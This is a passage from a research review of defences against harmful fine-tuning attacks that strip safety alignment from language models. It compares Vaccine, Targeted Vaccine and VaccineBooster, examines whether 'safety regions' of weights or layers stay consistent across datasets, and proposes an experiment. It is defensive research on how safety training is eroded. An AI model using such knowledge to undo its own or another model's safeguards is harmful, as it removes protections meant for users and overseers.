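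The similarity score instead most often selected feed-forward adapters in the first layers and attention adapters in the last few. It never selected some adapters in the middle, and it selected even fewer there in Mistral-7B. So the places where fine-tuning changed the safety neurons most were not necessarily those where a repair helped most. A defender who ranked layers by the amount of damage could focus on late attention and neglect layers 8–11.

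### Re-tests of Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine

The case for skipping the last layers began with an improvement over Vaccine, so Vaccine's performance in other studies matters. Three of the teams above used it as a baseline. Their measures differ, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row.

| Study and attack | Measure | Without Vaccine | With Vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosati and colleagues, 1,000 harmful examples | Classifier score, 0–1 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
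| Rosati and colleagues, 10,000 harmful examples | Classifier score, 0–1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Yi and colleagues, film reviews with 5% harmful data | Harmful score (%) | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Hsu and colleagues, summaries with 100 harmful examples | Attack success (%) | 45.45 | 94.85 |

Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack that Rosati and colleagues tested. Yi and colleagues found that it also failed to lower the harmful score in Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. Hsu and colleagues got a very poor result with Vaccine, possibly because their setup didn't suit the method, though they used the arrangement of adapters that they describe as its default.

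These results show that Vaccine's performance depends heavily on the model and training setup, so a nine-point difference between perturbing 20 layers and perturbing 32, measured in one setup, may not appear in another. They don't refute *Targeted Vaccine*, which might still work where Vaccine fails. *TamperBench* tested its own version of the complete Targeted Vaccine method, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

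A more recent defence perturbs every layer. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine's shifts with Booster's simulated attack in a method called VaccineBooster. The study has no test of Targeted Vaccine and no version that leaves out some of the layers. Its formula for the shift at each layer differs from Vaccine's in one important way:

εₗ = ρ·gₗ/‖gₗ‖

Vaccine divides each layer's gradient by the combined norm of all the gradients, but VaccineBooster divides it by that layer's own norm, so every layer gets a shift of length ρ. The last layers therefore shift as much as the first, even if their gradients are tiny. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, the combined shift has length 2√32, or about 11.3, compared with 2 in Vaccine.

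This would be a good setting to test Liu and colleagues' claim that perturbing the last layers weakens a defence, because any damage should be easier to see when those shifts are large. The test would compare VaccineBooster with and without the last ten layers, and ideally also include a version that leaves out ten other layers.

The published results can't replace that test. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, the model with VaccineBooster refused 2 of 10 harmful prompts, compared with 3 for a version that used only Vaccine's shifts and 5 for one that used only Booster. In a second run with identical settings, the VaccineBooster model refused 4. The experiment also didn't include a model with ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show whether shifting every layer helped or harmed.

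None of these studies includes the control with equal probabilities that would isolate the effect of Liu and colleagues' selection rule. The freezing experiment with RepNoise comes closest to testing the idea behind the rule. Against 10,000 harmful examples, freezing the early, middle and late layer groups gave scores of 0.73, 0.55 and 0.13. Ranking the groups by a gradient norm that shrinks with depth would give the same order, but so would ranking them by distance from the input. Showing that the norm adds anything would require a model in which the two rankings differ.

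## How the choice of harmful data changes the selection

A defender who ranks layers by their gradients on harmful data must choose that data without knowing what an attacker will use. If different harmful datasets lead to different layers being selected, a defence built with one dataset may fail against an attack with another. The Targeted Vaccine experiments don't show whether the selection depends on the dataset, because they varied only the number of harmful examples from a single source. The greedy searches of Zong and colleagues gave different orders on different benchmarks, which is some reason for concern.

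In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, though mostly on weights and neurons rather than layers. They argue that a safety region should meet three conditions. Changing it should change how the model responds to harmful requests, changing it should leave other abilities intact, and different safety datasets should lead to the same region. They say earlier work had checked the first two conditions to some extent but not the third.

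### Four methods and ten datasets

The team tested four published ways of finding a safety region, counting SNIP and Wanda as one because Wei and colleagues used both.

| Method | What it selects | How it selects | Examples per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP and Wanda | Single weights | Weight times gradient (SNIP) or weight times input size (Wanda) | 128 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | Effect of removing the row or column on the model's internal representation | 200 |
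| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | Size after extra safety training | 2,000 |
| Safety Layers | Consecutive layers | Angles between hidden embeddings, then scaling | 100 harmful questions, then several hundred harmless ones |

For each of the first three methods, the team used ten datasets. One came from the method's original study, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels.

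The SNIP, Wanda and NLSR datasets pair every harmful prompt with a refusal, while SafeNeuron uses only the prompts. The SNIP scores therefore depend on the gradient of the loss on refusals, whereas Targeted Vaccine ranks layers by the gradient on harmful answers. The experiment shows how selections change with different harmful prompts, but not how they would change with different harmful answers.

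Li, Su and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of components that all the selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|

For example, the selections {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of four distinct components, so their IoU is 0.5. Adding a third selection, {3, 4, 5}, lowers the IoU to 0.2 because all three share only one of five. Adding a dataset cannot raise the IoU, so the value for ten datasets is usually well below the value for a typical pair.

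The next table gives some of the results. The last column repeats the comparison after the team removed the components that the same method selected on ordinary instructions. For SNIP and Wanda, the ranges cover cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights in each matrix.

| Method | Model | IoU | IoU after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
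| Wanda | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The team concludes that current methods don't find a stable region independent of the dataset. That is correct by their standard, in which the ideal IoU is 1.

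### How much agreement an IoU of 0.29 represents

An IoU of 0.29 sounds low, but it is far above chance. If two selections each contain a random share q of the weights, they have q² in common and cover 2q − q² between them, so the expected IoU is about

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

For q = 1%, this is 0.005. For ten random selections, the expected value is practically zero, because a weight would have to appear in all ten by chance.

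An IoU of 0.29 means that between 31% and 80% of the weights in each SNIP selection are common to all ten datasets. SNIP always selects the same number of weights, so let each selection have size 1 and let c be the part that all ten share. The IoU is then c divided by the size of the union. If each remaining weight appears in only one selection, the union has size c + 10(1 − c) and c is 0.80. If each remaining weight appears in nine of the ten, the union has size c + 10(1 − c)/9 and c is 0.31. This overlap is substantial, but a defender who froze the weights selected using one dataset would still miss many of those selected using another.

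Wanda's selections agree across datasets much more than SNIP's do. This suggests that, for individual weights, gradients vary more between datasets than inputs do. But higher agreement doesn't mean Wanda is more accurate, because a score that ignored the data, such as the size of the weight alone, would have an IoU of 1.

The very low value for NLSR in Mistral may come from how LoRA stores updates. A LoRA update BA stays the same if someone swaps two columns of B and the matching rows of A, so two training runs can learn the same update but store it in different entries. An IoU that compares entries by position would then be low even though the updates are the same.

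The ten datasets are also not very varied, since nine come from the same collection. Li, Su and colleagues compared the datasets' average text embeddings (vectors that represent what a text is about) and found those nine nearly identical. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of the nine lowered the IoU after removal by only 3.3%. When the team reversed the order and added the dataset from the original study last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. Most of the disagreement in that case seems to come from changing the source rather than from drawing a new sample. With only two sources, though, it's hard to say how much a third would change the selection.

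### What the shared weights do

The IoU drops after removal because the weights shared across datasets are more likely than the rest to matter for ordinary instructions. Suppose ten selections share 30 weights and cover 100 in total, so the IoU is 0.30. If 20% of both the shared weights and the others also matter for ordinary instructions, removing them leaves 24 shared weights out of 80, and the IoU is still 0.30. If all 20 removed weights are shared, that leaves 10 out of 80, and the IoU falls to 0.125.

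For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU between safety datasets falls from 0.29 to 0.18 when the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions are removed from the top 1% for safety. SafeNeuron's IoU falls from 0.62 to 0.16 in the same model. Much of the agreement between safety datasets therefore comes from components the model uses to read and answer any request. This makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

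A selection might still be useful for defence even if it agrees poorly with selections made from other datasets. If a model has 100 weights that all help it refuse, a method might select a different 50 with each of two datasets, and freezing either half might protect the model equally well. Li, Su and colleagues didn't use their selections to defend or attack any models, and they describe their results as a test of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' reported benefits. They also suggest that a safety region could exist but have blurred edges, or that other neurons could take over when a defender freezes the selected ones.

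### One kind of harm at a time

Random samples from a mixed collection hide differences between kinds of harm, so the team built datasets that each contained a single category. They used five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron.

They then checked whether datasets with similar meanings led to similar selections. The table gives the correlation r between similarity in meaning and similarity in selection, before and after removing components important for ordinary instructions. An r of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

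| Method and model | Pairs of datasets | r | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP, Llama-2-13B-chat | 10 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda, both models | 10 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |

For SafeNeuron, r ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. The highest correlation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a p-value of 0.02 but explained only about 8% of the variation.

With SNIP or Wanda, a defender who uses drug-related requests would probably select somewhat different weights than one who uses cybercrime requests. The evidence for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat is weak, because chance could produce a correlation this large more than one time in ten. The p-values are also probably too low, because the ten pairs reuse the same five datasets and so aren't independent.

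### Repeating the Safety Layers search

The fourth method selects whole layers, so it is the most relevant to Targeted Vaccine. Li, Su and colleagues repeated its two stages separately. The first stage compares angles, and the second is a scaling search that counts refusals of harmless questions.

To test the first stage, the team replaced the 100 harmful questions with nine other sets and kept the harmless questions the same. In all four models, the gap between the angles stayed small in the first layers, widened in the middle and then levelled off, at nearly the same positions each time.

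The second stage failed even on the original questions. The code for deciding whether an answer was a refusal wasn't available, so the team tried a list of refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge. Neither method reproduced the number of refusals that *Safety Layers* reports for Llama-2 before any scaling. For Llama-3, the counts during the search differed in magnitude from the reported ones. For Phi-3-mini, the goal of the search is to find the lowest count, which seemed to occur only when the range reached the last layer, but *Safety Layers* puts the upper boundary at layer 15. The judge is unlikely to be the main problem, since it agreed closely with a human reader on 100 answers from each model.

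The team then repeated the search for the upper boundary with two new sets of harmless questions from OR-Bench. The refusal counts peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama-2, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama-3. *Safety Layers* puts the upper boundary at layer 14 in Llama-2 and layer 12 in Llama-3. In Phi-3-mini, the new questions produced no clear minimum.

These boundaries moved because the team changed the harmless questions, so the shift isn't evidence about the choice of harmful data. The result was stable when the team changed the harmful data in the first stage. The team didn't repeat the search for the lower boundary or the fine-tuning experiments. Freezing a range of middle layers may still protect a model as well as *Safety Layers* reports, even if nobody can say exactly where the range should end.

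The failed replication provides some new evidence about late layers, because the original search did not reach them. Two of the four Llama-2 peaks, at 24 and 29, are in the last ten layers, which Targeted Vaccine treats as irrelevant to safety. If these peaks aren't noise, strengthening some late layers makes the model refuse more harmless questions. But every range also includes the middle layers, so the late layers may have this effect only when the middle ones are strengthened too.

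### Why weights can change when layers don't

A ranking of layers can be stable even when there is little agreement between the selected weights. For example, in a model with two layers of four weights each, all equal to 1, the SNIP score of a weight is the size of its gradient. The table shows the gradients on three datasets.

| Dataset | Layer 1 | Norm | Layer 2 | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
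| A | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| C | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 5 | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 10 |

If we select the top two weights in each layer, we get the first two with dataset A and the last two with dataset B. The IoU of these selections is 0, but each layer has the same norm on both datasets, so Targeted Vaccine would treat the datasets identically. Datasets A and C lead to the same selected weights, so their IoU is 1, but they rank the layers in opposite orders.

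SNIP and Wanda compare weights only within a matrix, so their IoU can't reflect a difference like the one between A and C. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against ranking layers by gradient norm. Such a ranking is probably more stable than a selection of weights, because each layer of Llama-2-7B has about 200 million weights and many of the differences between them average out.

### Layer rankings that barely change

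Two studies that did rank layers or whole weight matrices on several datasets found much more agreement. Neither used harmful data.

In the first, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, looked for the parts of a model that matter most when it learns to follow instructions. They trained LoRA adapters until the loss settled, then froze everything and gave each weight matrix a score s that controls how much of its update the model keeps:

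W = W₀ + σ(s)·β·BA

Here σ(s) lies between 0 and 1, and β is LoRA's scaling constant. The team then trained only the scores, so a matrix gets a high score if keeping its update lowers the loss. The paper calls these matrices "layers", and Llama-2-7B has 225 of them.

Shi and colleagues compared the top 75% of matrices on three instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4, LIMA and No Robots. For each pair of datasets, the IoU was 0.90 or 0.91 in Llama-2-7B and between 0.89 and 0.93 in Mistral-7B. Changing only the random seed in Llama-2-7B gave an IoU of 0.91 or 0.92, so switching datasets changed that model's selection hardly more than switching seeds.

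The high numbers partly reflect the generous cut-off, since two random selections of 75% would have an IoU of 0.75/1.25, or 0.60. Comparing the matrices the method leaves out is fairer. At an IoU of 0.90, two selections of 169 matrices share about 160, and about 47 of the 56 matrices that each one leaves out are the same. This gives an IoU of 0.72 for the omitted matrices, compared with about 0.14 by chance, so the cut-off alone does not explain the agreement.

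The overlap was much lower in two other comparisons. Between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the IoU was only 0.70. The ranking of matrices after 1% of training had an IoU of 0.69 or 0.70 with the rankings from 25% onwards, while those later rankings had an IoU of 0.90 or above with one another. A ranking may therefore depend more on the model and the stage of training than on the dataset.

Shi and colleagues also ran a control that Targeted Vaccine lacks. When they froze the lowest-scoring matrices of Llama-2-7B during training on No Robots, the model scored 45.78% on a general knowledge test. Freezing two random selections of matrices gave 44.23% and 43.98%, and freezing nothing gave 44.58%. Freezing the last matrices gave 44.61%, and freezing the first gave 44.02%. These differences are small, but they are some evidence that choosing matrices by score works better than choosing them at random.

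In the second study, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tried to identify important layers before fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned five models on five ordinary datasets, then put the original weights back into one small group of neighbouring layers at a time and measured the loss on test data. A layer is critical if restoring its group raises the loss a lot.

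To compare the orders from different datasets, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers, then

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation r is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four layers, swapping the first two gives Σd² = 2 and r = 0.8. The average correlation between datasets was 0.815 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.873 for the 13B version, but only 0.607 for Phi-3-mini. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because the groups for neighbouring layers overlap and so tend to get similar ranks.

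The team found they could predict the order without fine-tuning. They ran text through the original model and used CKA, the similarity measure from the study by Zhu and colleagues, to compare each layer's hidden embeddings with those of its neighbours. The layers where the embeddings changed most were the critical ones. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the correlation between similarity and loss was between −0.835 and −0.880, depending on the dataset. The team calls the critical layers "data-oblivious" because finding them doesn't require the fine-tuning data. It still requires some text, but the choice of text had little effect, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 between the five datasets.

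In Llama-2-7B-chat, the embeddings changed most between layers 8 and 14, and hardly at all after layer 15. *Safety Layers* places that model's safety layers at 6–14. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues found nearly the same region with maths problems, general instructions and quiz questions, so the region probably isn't specific to safety. The angle between harmful and harmless questions may widen there because the model's representation of any text changes most in those layers. The region can still matter for defence. The team reports that freezing critical layers cut the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%.

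*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that a few early layers contribute heavily across tasks and that removing them makes performance collapse. But in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026), the important layers were the same across datasets when models rewrote text, but not when they classified the purpose of a revision.

A layer ranking that is stable across harmful datasets is useful to a defender only if it reflects the layers' role in safety. If gradient norms mostly reflect depth, every harmful dataset will give nearly the same order, so a comparison between harmful datasets also needs a harmless one.

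### Whether safety and general ability share directions

If safety and general ability depend on the same changes to the weights, protecting the layers that matter most for refusal would also restrict ordinary learning, even if a ranking identified those layers correctly. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to test whether safety and general ability share these changes.

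As in SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA, they started from the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its base model. They split this difference into directions, ordered by how much of it each accounts for. Then they trained the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful examples from BeaverTails, and kept only the part of the update along the top directions. For example, if the top direction is (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4), they keep (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length.

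Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top directions captured no more of the harmful update than of the maths update, which is evidence against their being specific to safety. For both kinds of training, the top directions kept about the same share of the update's squared length as random directions did. They also report that updates along the top directions were more effective for both purposes, making the model better at maths in one case and more harmful in the other.

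The top directions did not always have a large advantage over random ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping 75% of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. In the smallest Qwen model, the top directions scored 1.90 and the controls scored 1.92 and 1.83. The evidence that these directions aren't specific to safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have an especially large effect.

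The team also trained models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the top directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. In a third test, they compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates, not between the harmful update and the reversed safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the first two tests one layer at a time and found no layer that separated safety from general learning.

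This limits what layer selection can achieve, but the choice of layers still matters. A layer could be essential for refusal and also useful for maths. In the *Safety Layers* experiments, freezing the middle layers barely affected performance on the customer's task, perhaps because the other layers could learn it instead.

The paper makes a similar claim about hidden embeddings, which can be true even though probes separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Suppose two harmful requests have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two harmless ones have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane and has (1, 0) as its main direction, so by a measure of shared directions, the pairs overlap completely. Yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them without error. The result for embeddings therefore shows that harmful requests don't have their own set of directions,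 but not that a model represents them in the same way as harmless ones.

### An experiment that swaps the harmful dataset

No published study seems to have ranked layers by harmful gradient norm on one harmful dataset, repeated the ranking on another and compared the two. The experiment would be fairly simple, and the first four steps need no training beyond a safety-trained model:

1. Choose four harmful datasets from different sources, such as BeaverTails, malware requests, fraud requests and harmful requests in another language. Each prompt needs a compliant answer, and the answers should have similar lengths in every dataset.
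2. Draw five samples of 200 examples from each, to separate the effect of the source from the luck of the draw.
3. Add two harmless datasets, such as ordinary instructions and maths problems, and a version of each harmful dataset with refusals in place of the compliant answers.
4. Measure the gradient norm on the hidden embedding at every layer, in the same model, and calculate the rank correlation between every two samples.
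5. Run Targeted Vaccine with the norms from each harmful dataset, and attack every resulting model with each of the four datasets.

If the correlations are high between samples from the same source but low between samples from different sources, the defender's choice of data matters. If they are high across all the datasets, harmful and harmless, the norms mostly reflect layer depth. The best result for Targeted Vaccine would be high correlations among the harmful datasets and much lower ones with the harmless datasets. The datasets with refusals would show whether the prompt or the answer is responsible for any difference.

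Rank correlation alone could be misleading, because Targeted Vaccine uses the norms as probabilities for selecting layers. Suppose four layers have norms of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 on one dataset and the reverse on another. The rank correlation is −1, but every layer's probability in the first draw changes by less than one percentage point. Comparing the probabilities directly would show how small the change is. Repeating the measurements at several points in safety training would also make sense, because Targeted Vaccine recalculates the norms during training and Shi and colleagues got a different ranking very early on.

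The last step gives 16 combinations of defence and attack. If the choice of data matters, the harmful score should be lowest when the norms and the attack use data from the same source. The experiment also needs two controls. One draws layers with equal probability, which the original study did not include, and the other uses norms from harmless data. If the second control protects the model just as well, the defender doesn't need harmful data to choose layers.

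Each configuration would need several runs. The 21 Targeted Vaccine scores from different settings have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. With five runs of each of two configurations, the standard error of the difference would be about

2.1 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.3 points

A true difference of three points would then usually be visible, but a difference of one point would not. Five runs of the four defences and two controls would take 30 rounds of safety training and 120 rounds of fine-tuning, since each aligned model can be reused for all four attacks.
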